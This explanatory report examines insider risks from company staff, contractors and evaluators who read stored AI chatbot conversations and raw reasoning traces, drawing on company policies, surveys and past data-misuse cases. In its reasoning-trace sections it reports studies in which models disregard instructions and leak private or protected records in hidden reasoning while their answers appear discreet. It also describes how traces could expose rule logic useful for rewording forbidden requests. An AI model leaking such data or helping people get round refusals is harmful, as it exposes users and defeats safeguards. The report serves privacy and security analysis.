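# Insider threats from the staff who read AI conversations and reasoning traces

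## Who reads AI conversations and reasoning traces?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta store people's conversations with their chatbots. They let some employees, workers at contracting firms and sometimes independent evaluators read part of these records. These readers look for dangerous or forbidden uses, trace faults, handle complaints and help train later models to give good answers.

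A transcript is the stored record of a conversation, or of a session in which an AI agent carries out a task for a user. A reader is anyone whose job lets them open transcripts. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it, take a bribe, give in to pressure or expose data through carelessness. Readers log in with credentials the company issued, so they don't have to break in as a hacker would. The size of the risk therefore depends first on who can open which text, for what purpose, and how long the text is kept.

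### From stored message to decision

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for help with an angry letter to a former business partner, and after an hour starts asking where the man parks his car. By then OpenAI has stored every message and reply, and automated systems have scanned them for possible rule violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) lists the tools used for this, which include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders. A flagged conversation is one that a system or a report has marked for possible human review.

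Only some flagged conversations reach a person. On ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, a flag usually leads to a warning to the user or a blocked reply, and the company may also stop the user from sharing the chat. Other flagged conversations wait in a queue for a trained reviewer, who looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. One suspicious message can therefore expose much of what the user wrote before it. In the case of the letter, the reviewer may see the whole hour of conversation, including the failed business, the debts and whatever else the user confided before the car came up.

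The reviewer then labels the case. If it looks harmless or low-risk, the reviewer dismisses it or moves it down the queue. If the user has committed an offence that calls for a ban, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones. If the user appeals, someone looks at the case again. If the conversation shows signs of serious real-world harm, it goes to a more thorough investigation. Staff there assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, and OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

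OpenAI says it needs human reviewers because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. A crime novelist, a frightened creditor and a stalker might all ask the same question about the car. This is a good argument for having people review borderline cases, but a weaker one for clear cases, such as an exact match with a known illegal image. In at least one area, its work against child sexual abuse material, OpenAI has its experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it.

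Most flagged conversations are harmless because real threats are rare. An invented review team, the example operation, has 500 readers who each open 100 transcripts a day, 20 days a month. Together they read 50,000 transcripts a day and a million a month. In an eight-hour day, each reader has slightly under five minutes per transcript. In this example, the chatbot carries 50 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 contains a real threat. The classifier catches nine threats in ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It therefore flags 450 of the 500 real threats and about 50,000 harmless conversations each day, slightly more in total than the team can read. Only about one flagged transcript in 112 contains a threat. A higher threshold for flagging would keep many harmless conversations out of review, but the classifier would also miss more of the 500 threats.

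### The groups of readers

The reviewers in that queue work in trust and safety, the department that enforces a company's usage rules. They see a conversation because something about it looks wrong.

Contractors who rate answers see a different selection of chats, which can include ordinary ones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated on 29 June 2026, and its accompanying Q&A describe this work for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Reviewers, some of them at outside firms, judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models. The task needs people because Google wants the models to match human judgement. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms, but the text itself may still identify the user. A pasted CV, for example, can include a name, address and work history. Contractors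 on Meta's chatbots have reported seeing such identifying details.

Engineers and support staff usually read a transcript because something has broken. A fault may depend on the exact wording of a prompt or on one uploaded file, so they can't reproduce it from a summary. They may also need account details that raters don't. Lawyers and their staff are a smaller group that also needs access case by case.

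Safety researchers study how models behave, including how they reason before answering. Much of their material comes from tests, but it can also include real conversations. Anthropic reserves the right, in its undated help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, to use flagged conversations to improve its detection models and advance its safety research. Researchers read by hand partly because they are looking for behaviour that nobody has built a detector for yet.

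Outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the American non-profit METR, examine models on behalf of the public or by agreement with the developer. They mostly read transcripts from their own tests, so they pose less risk to users' privacy than the other groups do. Their access may put the company's secrets at greater risk, especially when they see the full reasoning.

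### Raw reasoning traces and their summaries

Many recent models write a draft before they answer, in which they restate the problem, try approaches and correct themselves. The unedited draft, which software separates from the final answer, is called the raw reasoning trace. Users usually see only a summary of it, often written by another model, or nothing. When OpenAI released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the raw text. Its reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

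The difference also matters for privacy. Suppose a user asks whether one glass of wine is safe with lithium tablets. The summary might be a single line about checking how the medicine interacts with alcohol. The raw trace might contain an inference that the user probably has bipolar disorder, since lithium is a common treatment for it, and a reference to a custody hearing mentioned in an earlier message. A person with access to the trace can then read a diagnosis that the user never wrote down and that may be wrong, linked to a legal dispute.

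Safety researchers have the greatest need for raw, unedited traces. A summary is safer, but it may leave out the false start or odd remark that would show why a model misbehaved.

### What the companies' policies allow

According to an OpenAI consumer help page current in early December 2026, a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, or improve OpenAI's models. Users can opt out only of the last of these. OpenAI says it logs all access. Similarly, users of Google's Gemini can turn off a setting called Keep Activity to stop future chats from going to reviewers who improve the service, but human reviewers may still read those chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

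Anthropic's default is the opposite of OpenAI's. According to an undated help page about its consumer products, employees cannot open conversations unless the user agrees to share them as part of giving feedback, or designated trust-and-safety staff need them to enforce Anthropic's rules. Both companies can therefore read a conversation on suspicion without asking the user. Anthropic's help page on sensitive data adds another group. If users allow Anthropic to improve its models with their chats, a small number of staff involved in training may have access, after software has removed the link to the user's ID. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the first page has not been updated since the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic introduced this use of consumer chats, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The current consumer policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

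Meta warned users in its 2025 terms for AI services that it might review their conversations, by machine or by hand.

How long a company keeps a transcript depends heavily on whether anyone has singled it out. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on 10 September 2026, and Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?* give their retention periods.

| Consumer service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
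|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | No stated period for content behind a ban |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years after human review, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 for the classifier's scores |

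The conversations that staff are most likely to read therefore tend to be kept longest. For a Claude user, a flag can extend how long a deleted chat is kept from 30 days to two years, and by the earlier calculation a large share of flags may be mistakes. Google's wording doesn't make clear which of its two retention periods applies when a safety reviewer opens a chat from someone who has turned Keep Activity off. Its general rule for reviewed chats suggests three years.

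Business customers get narrower terms, but people may still be able to read their data. On a page dated 8 January 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on this data by default and lets customers on several plans decide how long it keeps the data. For data sent through its API, the interface other firms use to build on its models, OpenAI says authorised employees may have access for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and that specialised contractors may also have access. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy documents, captured this wording on 26 July 2026. The administrators of a ChatGPT business account, who may be the user's own employer, can also see its content.

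Under Google's terms for business, education and public-sector accounts (updated 6 October 2026), content is "not human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside the customer's organisation without permission. On a strict reading, this rules out human review for training but leaves open whether a Google employee could read a conversation in an abuse investigation. Administrators choose how long the Gemini app keeps saved conversations, up to 36 months.

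Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. That changed for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Staff may open the conversations only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request, and access is limited to a small set of approved reviewers working under technical restrictions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the 30-day minimum to the newest models, which joined its list on 9 November 2026. Eligible customers can again have zero retention with some of these models for internal business use, but only temporarily, while Anthropic introduces a system that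 lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI says it has a "limited number" of readers and Anthropic a "small number", but neither gives a figure. Nor do they estimate how many conversations the readers open or how many flags are false. The companies' pages barely mention raw reasoning traces. Google lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects, but OpenAI's privacy policy defines content as what the user puts in, and Anthropic's retention rules cover "inputs and outputs", so a user cannot easily tell whether either policy covers reasoning traces.

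### How sensitive users think their chats are

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Participants rated 14 kinds of personal information as "highly sensitive", "sensitive" or "not sensitive", and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. That placed chats above emails and social media posts but below text messages and phone calls. When asked whether their chats would stay private, participants gave an average answer of 40 on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral.

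Even so, 47% of them had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances, 27% mental health and 13% legal questions. These are shares of users, so we can't tell from them how many of the million transcripts a month in the example operation would cover these topics. They may also be too low for the most embarrassing topics, since the participants reported much less sexual roleplay than other studies of chatbot use have found.

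The survey also included an experiment in which each participant judged 30 short scenarios about someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company made no detectable difference, but procedure had a small effect. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100 compared with asking for consent in advance, and leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2. Even with consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details, the estimated rating was only about 41, which is below neutral.

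None of the scenarios involved a company's own reviewer opening a flagged chat, so the result applies to that case only by analogy. The sample also had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the country. The participants at least knew about the thing they distrusted, but many people may not know that human review exists. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026 gave AI users and non-users a list of privacy facts, including that employees can review chats, and 43% had known none of them. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the finding.

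## What could a reader do with that access?

A reader can do harm by opening transcripts outside their assigned work or by misusing the transcripts they are assigned. A company can detect unauthorised access by comparing its records of what a reader opened with their work list. Misuse of an assigned transcript may not show up in those records at all, because the reader was allowed to open it.

### Six kinds of harm

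The people in the following cases are invented.

Suppose a trust-and-safety reviewer is getting divorced. She types her husband's email address into the search tool and reads what he asked the chatbot about money and moving out. She tells nobody, but she goes into the settlement talks knowing things he had told only the chatbot. To look up an acquaintance this way, a reader needs little more than a search tool or some other way to pick out that person's transcript.

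A contractor who rates answers could come across a draft merger agreement that a company lawyer had pasted in to get a summary. He could photograph the screen with his phone and sell the pictures to a share trader. Even if software had removed the lawyer's account details, the trader could still use the document because it names both companies.

Another reviewer recognises a flagged user as her cousin, who has been asking how to find a woman's new address. While an investigator prepares to refer the case to the police, the reviewer texts her cousin to delete his account. He carries on with an open model on his own laptop, where no company monitors what he asks. The woman is most at risk, and she may never have used the chatbot.

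A fraud gang could bribe a reader to close flags on its scam messages by labelling them as fiction. In a large queue, these dismissals are hard to spot because they look like all the others. In the example operation, only about one flagged transcript in 112 contains a real threat, so an honest reader dismisses about 99 of the 100 they open each day. But the bribed reader has to receive the gang's cases. If software assigns flags at random among 500 readers, that reader has a one-in-500 chance of getting a given flag. If readers can choose cases from the queue, the bribed reader can close many more of the gang's flags.

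A rater could take money from a food supplement company to mark down every answer that says its pills don't work. A model trained on those ratings may become more willing to recommend the pills. One rater out of 500 supplies 0.2% of the ratings, which is probably too little to matter on a common topic. But if only three raters read Welsh, each supplies about a third of the Welsh ratings. A deliberately bad rating is also hard to tell from an honest mistake.

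Finally, a reader could expose a user's data by accident. For example, a reader who can't follow a conversation in Portuguese might paste it into a free translation website in order to judge the case properly. The website could then keep a copy of the text, including private details such as the user's HIV test result.

### A rate of misuse for the example operation

If five of the 500 readers in the example operation each made two improper openings a day, that would come to 200 a month, or 0.02% of the team's 1,000,000 openings. Both the team and these numbers are invented.

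Across the whole team, one opening in 5,000 is improper. For each of the five readers, the rate is one in 50 (40 out of 2,000), so someone who already knows whose work to check can find the misuse much more easily.

The count of 200 also excludes most of the harms above. The divorcing reviewer's case would count. But if the merger agreement, the cousin's conversation, the scam messages, the supplement ratings and the Portuguese transcript were each on the reader's own work list, they would not. A company that caught every improper opening would still miss them, because the reader was assigned to open them.

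The harm from 200 openings depends on whose conversations the reader opens. Looking at the chats of neighbours and old classmates forty times is a serious breach of privacy, but opening the accounts of one group of political exiles as many times could put people in prison.

### The curious, the bribed, the recruited and the careless

If a company knows only that someone opened an actor's transcript, it can't tell whether that person was a fan or already had a buyer for it. This matters because a safeguard that stops a curious fan may not stop someone who intends to sell the transcript.

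Curious readers tend to act on impulse, and most of them want to keep their jobs. They have little reason to plan how to hide what they do. An audit trail records who opened which data, when and for what stated reason. If somebody checks it, it should catch many of these readers, and knowing about the checks may deter others. Preventing readers from searching by name removes most of the temptation.

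Readers offered a bribe weigh the money against the chance of getting caught. If they sell only what turns up in their assigned work, the audit trail looks clean. Masking names and other details leaves them with less to sell. A two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to approve an action, may force the buyer to bribe two people. That makes sense for closing a serious flag, but it would be very expensive for 50,000 routine openings a day.

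Recruited readers work for someone else, such as a government or a rival company, over a longer period. They may have taken the job for that purpose, or agreed later out of conviction, for money or because someone threatened their relatives. The recruiter can tell them which accounts to look for, and may protect or reward them if they lose their jobs. Gonzales reports in *Two Twitter Employees Charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia* that US prosecutors charged two former employees with searching thousands of private accounts on behalf of Saudi Arabia. In 2024, the Justice Department announced an indictment that accused a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China. The threat of dismissal is a weak deterrent for recruited readers. A rule of least privilege works better because it gives people only the access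 their current task needs, for only as long as the task needs it, which limits what even a determined reader can reach.

Careless readers don't think they are doing anything wrong, so the threat of punishment has little effect on them. Better tools are more effective. If the review software had included a translator, the reader with the Portuguese transcript would have had no reason to visit an outside website. A block on copying text would also have stopped the attempt.

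People can move from one group to another. For example, someone who finds out that a reader once looked up an ex-partner can blackmail that reader. Some readers also leak because they believe the public ought to know something, and whether that counts as misuse depends on what they disclose and to whom.

### The recording case at OpenAI

A motive can remain uncertain even after an arrest, as in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on one of OpenAI's product teams. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. They allege that he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

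No court has yet tried these allegations, which concern recordings of meetings, not users' transcripts. OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed customer data, source code or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*).

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Ortutay and Marcelo reported on 19 October that prosecutors hadn't said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says a later defence motion stated that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent.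 Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors have since asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December.

The evidence doesn't show which of the four groups he would belong to, if any. If the allegations are true, limits on who may open transcripts would have made no difference, because the recorder picked up what people said in a room. The contractor who photographs his screen bypasses software controls in a similar way. An audit trail records that he opened the merger agreement, but not that he photographed it.

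### Private details in raw reasoning traces

Raw reasoning traces can repeat private details that the final answer leaves out.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They invented 20 people and gave each a profile with 26 pieces of information, such as name, age and health conditions. They also chose eight errands, including booking a restaurant and making a medical appointment. In each of 4,160 prompts, they gave a model one profile and one errand, then asked for one piece of information, which it should share only if the errand required it. For example, a doctor needs a patient's age, but a restaurant doesn't. They also instructed the model to use a placeholder whenever it reasoned about private data. Another model then checked the traces and answers for leaks.

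The study covered 13 open models, eight of which were trained to reason before answering. These eight mostly failed to follow the placeholder instruction. Private data appeared in 49% to 55% of the traces from six of them. The other two were s1-32B, at 19%, and its successor, s1.1-32B, at 78%. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in only about 5% of its traces.

The cause seems fairly mechanical. The researchers sorted 100 leaking traces by hand and attributed about three-quarters of the leaks to the model restating the one detail in question. For example, to decide whether to share someone's age, the model first wrote down the age.

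When the researchers forced three of the models to reason for 1,050 tokens (short chunks of text) instead of 175, the share of traces with at least one private detail rose by about 12 percentage points on average. The final answers became more discreet, by about 10 points, so a discreet answer is weak evidence that the trace behind it contains no private details.

A reader with access can open a model's trace directly, while an outsider has to trick the model into revealing it. In one study, a simple trick revealed at least one extra private detail in about a quarter of cases.

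The study covered only open models, partly because many commercial ones hide their raw traces, and it used invented people. All the private details were also in the prompt, so a reader with access to the whole transcript would have seen them anyway. The trace adds most to the risk when a company has removed personal details from the conversation but left them in the trace, or when the user has uploaded something long. A reader with five minutes per transcript can't finish a 90-page medical file, but may find the one diagnosis that matters in the trace.

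In a later study, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested whether models exposed other people's data. He invented services, including a hospital portal and a tax office, whose instructions to the model contained the records of three people. One was the logged-in user, and the model was not to reveal anything about the other two. Protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. One model, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, rarely revealed protected records in its answers but exposed them in half its replies once the reasoning was counted. A smaller Olmo model did so in up to 32% of replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data.

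So a reader who opens a patient's question about visiting hours could come across a stranger's psychiatric diagnosis. The models also did most of their reasoning in English, and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records into it, so the reader might not need to know the patient's language.

Traces can also contain conclusions that the user never stated, like the diagnosis inferred from the lithium question. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 tasks in which an agent could infer sensitive information from scattered facts. Turning on reasoning lowered the leakage rate in final answers from 89% to 81%, but some traces contained the sensitive conclusion even when the answer withheld it. Users can't correct a wrong inference in a trace because they never see it.

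Studies disagree about how easy the problem is to fix. Otroshi Shahreza instructed models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, but no model showed a significant drop in the leaks that appeared only in its reasoning. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*. Instructions worked best for the most capable models, further training worked for weaker ones, and both substantially reduced the personal data in traces with little loss of usefulness. The results may differ partly because Otroshi Shahreza tested fairly small, less capable open models. If so, the leading commercial models may leak less than his figures suggest, but outsiders can't easily check this while the companies hide the raw text.

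A company could instead remove private details with a filter. When Green and colleagues filtered the reasoning trace before the model answered, the model's usefulness fell by about 8 percentage points on average, while the privacy of its answers rose by only 3. Usefulness fell because the model had to answer from the edited trace. A company can avoid this by editing only the stored copy after the user has received the answer, although safety researchers may lose details they need. The filter will also miss some private details. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several kinds of filter and found none that worked best for every model.

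### Dangerous content, training material and clues to the rules

A model can refuse a dangerous request after reasoning about it in detail. For example, if a user asks how to make a toxic gas at home, the model may refuse, but its trace may name the ingredients as it works out why the request is dangerous. Green and colleagues cite work by two other teams in 2025 that found that traces from open models such as DeepSeek-R1 often include harmful content even when the final answer is safe. A reviewer who handles weapons cases would see a high concentration of such traces. The extra danger is hard to estimate because some of the content will be wrong or easy to find elsewhere, and newer commercial models may produce less of it.

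Traces are also valuable to rivals, who can train their own models to imitate them. This is one reason OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1. A rival may not need many traces. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by training an existing model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. A reader in the example operation opens that many transcripts in ten working days. The comparison exaggerates the risk somewhat, because the s1 team chose its questions for quality, difficulty and variety, and a queue of flagged chats would make much poorer training material. An outside evaluator who tests a model on hard mathematics or programming problems sees traces closer to what a rival would want.

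Finally, traces can help people get round a company's rules. "Deliberative Alignment: Reasoning Enables Safer Language Models" describes how OpenAI trains models to reason explicitly about safety instructions before answering. The trace may then paraphrase the relevant rule and explain which detail of the request broke it. A reader could collect a few dozen of these explanations and sell advice on how to reword forbidden requests. The explanations would reveal more about why the model refuses than about why a conversation is sent to a human, since separate classifiers do much of the flagging. But trust-and-safety reviewers can also learn about the classifiers from the conversations in their queue.

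## What have employees done with access to private data?

Employees of technology companies have looked up former partners, watched colleagues at home and passed critics' details to a foreign government. The best-documented cases are from Google, Uber, Twitter and Ring, where much of what happened has been confirmed or alleged in court papers, by a regulator or by the company itself. None of these cases involved a chatbot, but in each one someone misused access that their employer had given them, and staff who read AI transcripts could do the same.

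### The Google engineer

In July 2010 Google dismissed David Barksdale, a 27-year-old site reliability engineer in Kirkland, Washington. His job was to keep Google's services running, and he could log in to users' accounts to trace faults. According to *Gawker* (2010), which broke the story that September, he spied for months on at least four teenagers he had met through a local technology group. Search Engine Journal's *Google Fires Engineer For Privacy Violations* adds that he opened contact lists and used his access to undo one user's block on him.

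He told the teenagers what he had found, apparently to impress or intimidate them. Google quietly fired him after their parents complained, according to eCampus News' *Google engineer fired for accessing teens’ Gmail, chat logs* (2010). Google confirmed that it had dismissed him for breaking its privacy policies, and Kincaid (2010) noted that the company did not deny any of Gawker's account.

Narrowing access would have been hard for someone in his job, because a fault can occur in any account. AI companies have the same difficulty with the engineers who trace faults in their systems. Routinely comparing the accounts he opened with the faults he was working on might have exposed him sooner, because his repair work was unlikely to require opening the accounts of four teenagers from the same club.

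### Uber's God View

Uber's staff had a tool called God View, which showed the company's cars and waiting customers on a live map. In November 2014 Johana Bhuiyan, a BuzzFeed reporter, took an Uber to the company's New York office for an interview. Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber in New York, was waiting for her and told her he had been tracking her. *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations* (Gibson, 2014) relays BuzzFeed's finding that the tool was widely available to corporate employees.

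The reporter had good reason to worry about who could see her movements, even if Mohrer only wanted to greet her at the door. In the same month, another Uber executive had suggested hiring people to look into the private lives of journalists who criticised the company. Uber investigated Mohrer and said in a statement on 18 November that its policy barred all employees from accessing customers' data except for a limited set of business purposes, and that data security specialists continually monitored and audited access.

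The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that the second claim was untrue. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Uber, issued in final form in 2018, the company built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but did not design or staff it to handle thousands of employees and temporary workers. Uber stopped using the system in about August 2015 and began work on another. From then until May 2016, it did not promptly follow up on alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of a few high-profile insiders, such as its own executives. It checked access to other customers' accounts only if an employee reported a colleague.

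In Reveal's *Uber said it protects you from spying. Security sources say otherwise* (2016), Ward Spangenberg, a former forensic investigator at Uber, said that employees had tracked politicians, celebrities and their own former partners. He said this in a sworn declaration, but he was suing Uber over his dismissal, so he had a reason to make the company look bad. Other evidence partly supports him. Michael Sierchio, a former senior security engineer, told Reveal that staff could look up anyone's ride on a flimsy excuse and without approval, and three other former security staff anonymously confirmed both men's accounts. Spangenberg also said that Uber's system flagged searches only for customers labelled "MVPs", which resembles the gap the FTC later described.

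Uber told Reveal that it had dismissed "fewer than 10" people for improper access. Its security chief, John Flynn, told staff in a memo that much of the story was out of date and that Uber granted access by role and purpose, logged all of it and audited it routinely. *Uber Security Head Warns Staff After Latest Tracking Controversy* (Roberts and Kokalitcheva, 2016) published the memo in full. Flynn and the FTC may both be right, because he was describing December 2016 and the FTC's account of unanswered alerts ends in May.

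OpenAI, too, says it logs all access to user content. But as the Uber case shows, a company can log every lookup and still leave nobody with the time to review the logs.

### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

Employees at Google and Uber misused private data mostly out of curiosity and personal grudges. US prosecutors say the Saudi government recruited two Twitter employees to obtain information about its critics.

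One of them, Ali Alzabarah, was a site reliability engineer like Barksdale. Prosecutors allege that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users between 21 May and 18 November 2015, according to WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*. The users included Omar Abdulaziz, a prominent dissident who later became close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi law enforcement had also requested data on at least 33 of the users through Twitter's emergency procedure. An employee already working for a government can give it data that the company's lawyers might refuse to release.

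CyberScoop's *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on critics of Saudi Arabia* reports that the data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone is. Exposing these details may put a dissident who posts anonymously in more danger than exposing their messages.

Over those six months, Alzabarah allegedly searched for an average of about 33 users a day. Each of the five dishonest readers in the example operation makes only two improper openings a day, hidden among 98 proper ones. CBS News reported that neither Twitter employee's job required access to users' private information, so Alzabarah's searches should have been much easier to spot. Twitter could have blocked such searches or sent an alert for every one, but an alert for every opening would be useless for a reviewer whose job is to open 100 transcripts a day.

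*The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2019, they believed he was in Saudi Arabia. He has not faced trial, so the figures for his searches remain allegations.

The other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, did go on trial. Prosecutors alleged that he received $300,000 and a watch worth at least $20,000, then showed FBI agents a false invoice to pass the money off as a consulting fee, according to Courthouse News. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to more than three years in prison. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025) reports that an appeal court upheld the conviction but ordered the sentence to be reconsidered. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one part of the verdict,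 his conviction for obstructing the investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle, where he falsified the invoice, rather than in California. The ruling did not clear him of working for Saudi Arabia.

### Ring's bedroom cameras

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbells and security cameras. Some customers put the cameras in bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors could open, download and share every customer's videos until the summer of 2017, whether or not their jobs required it. Ring's handbook banned misusing data and staff signed an agreement not to do it, but Ring gave no privacy or security training until May 2018.

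The FTC alleged that between June and August 2017 one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom". A female colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first dismissed the report, saying it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed it on only after noticing that the man was watching nothing but "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

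The supervisor's first reaction was understandable. Engineers did open many accounts, so a high count was weak evidence of misuse. His choice of accounts exposed the man. In the example operation, a reviewer who opened 100 transcripts a day, all from women in one town, would have the same total as an honest colleague.

Ring responded in September 2017 by requiring customer service agents to get a customer's consent before watching their videos, but hundreds of other people still had full access. Four months later, a male employee used a female colleague's email address to look up her camera and watched her recordings. The divorcing reviewer found her husband's chats the same way.

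In February 2018, when Ring was trying to look more attractive to buyers, it limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. A year later it required most staff to get the customer's consent before accessing videos. Misuse continued. In May 2018 an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings. From March 2018 to September 2019, another employee gave Ring devices to numerous people and watched their videos without their knowledge, continuing for seven months after the consent rule began. The FTC did not explain how he got round the limits, but he may have kept control of the accounts when he handed out the devices. Ring heard about it in August 2020 from a whistleblower, who alleged that the man had taken copies of the videos when he left.

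### Facebook, ByteDance, Tesla and the NSA

*An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by the reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, gives one of the few counts of dismissals. Facebook fired 52 people for misusing user data between January 2014 and August 2015, most of them men looking up women. Facebook may have had a worse problem than Uber, whose count was "fewer than 10", or it may have looked harder for misuse.

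ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking to them. The employees compared IP addresses to see whether the journalists had been near suspected sources. Unlike in the other cases, the staff were acting for an internal investigation rather than for themselves, so checks by managers would be little help if the managers wanted the same information.

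Tesla's case is probably the closest to the work of people who rate chatbot answers. In April 2023 Reuters reported, citing former employees, that staff had shared images from customers' cars in internal chats between 2019 and 2022, including images of crashes and a naked man. Some of the staff labelled images to train Tesla's driving software, so looking at the pictures was their job. Their misconduct was sharing the pictures for fun, which an audit trail would not have shown.

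The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and vets its staff more strictly than most technology companies do. Even so, its inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley in September 2013 that the agency had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. Several people had looked up the phone numbers of partners or former partners. Some cases came to light only when the person confessed, for example during a lie-detector test. The security writer Bruce Schneier says that none of the staff who spied on partners was prosecuted.

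### How the cases came to light

The table sets out the best-documented incidents.

| Case | What the access allowed | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Main missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Opening users' email and chat accounts | Months | Parents complained | Checks on which accounts engineers opened |
| Uber's New York manager | Following a customer's ride live | One known trip | He told the reporter | A stated reason for each lookup |
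| Twitter engineer (alleged) | Seeing users' contact details and IP addresses | About six months | Intelligence officials warned Twitter | Access limited to what the job needed |
| Ring employee, 2017 | Watching and downloading any customer's video | About three months | A colleague reported him | Access limits, and alerts on unusual viewing |
| Ring employee, 2018 | Finding a camera by its owner's email address | Not known | An employee reported it | A block on searching for a named person |

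In all five incidents a person raised the alarm. Ring had no basic monitoring at the time, so this doesn't show that automated checks don't work. At Uber, Spangenberg said that an internal team searched the database for unusual activity and referred the people it caught for dismissal. He also thought that someone who knew what they were doing could avoid detection indefinitely. The team could find conspicuous misuse but had trouble finding misuse that resembled normal work.

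Written rules did not prevent any of these incidents. Google had what it called strict privacy policies, Uber banned unauthorised access, and Ring's staff had signed an agreement. These rules still matter because they give a company clear grounds to dismiss someone, but dismissal comes after the harm. Dismissal was also the usual penalty, and of the five people in the table, only the Twitter engineer is known to have faced criminal charges.

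### What the regulators required

New York's attorney general acted first, reaching a settlement in January 2016 in which Uber agreed to encrypt riders' location data and to add authentication before an employee could reach sensitive personal information. Uber also paid $20,000 for failing to give timely notice of a separate data breach in 2014 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2016), though news reports often describe the payment as a fine for God View.

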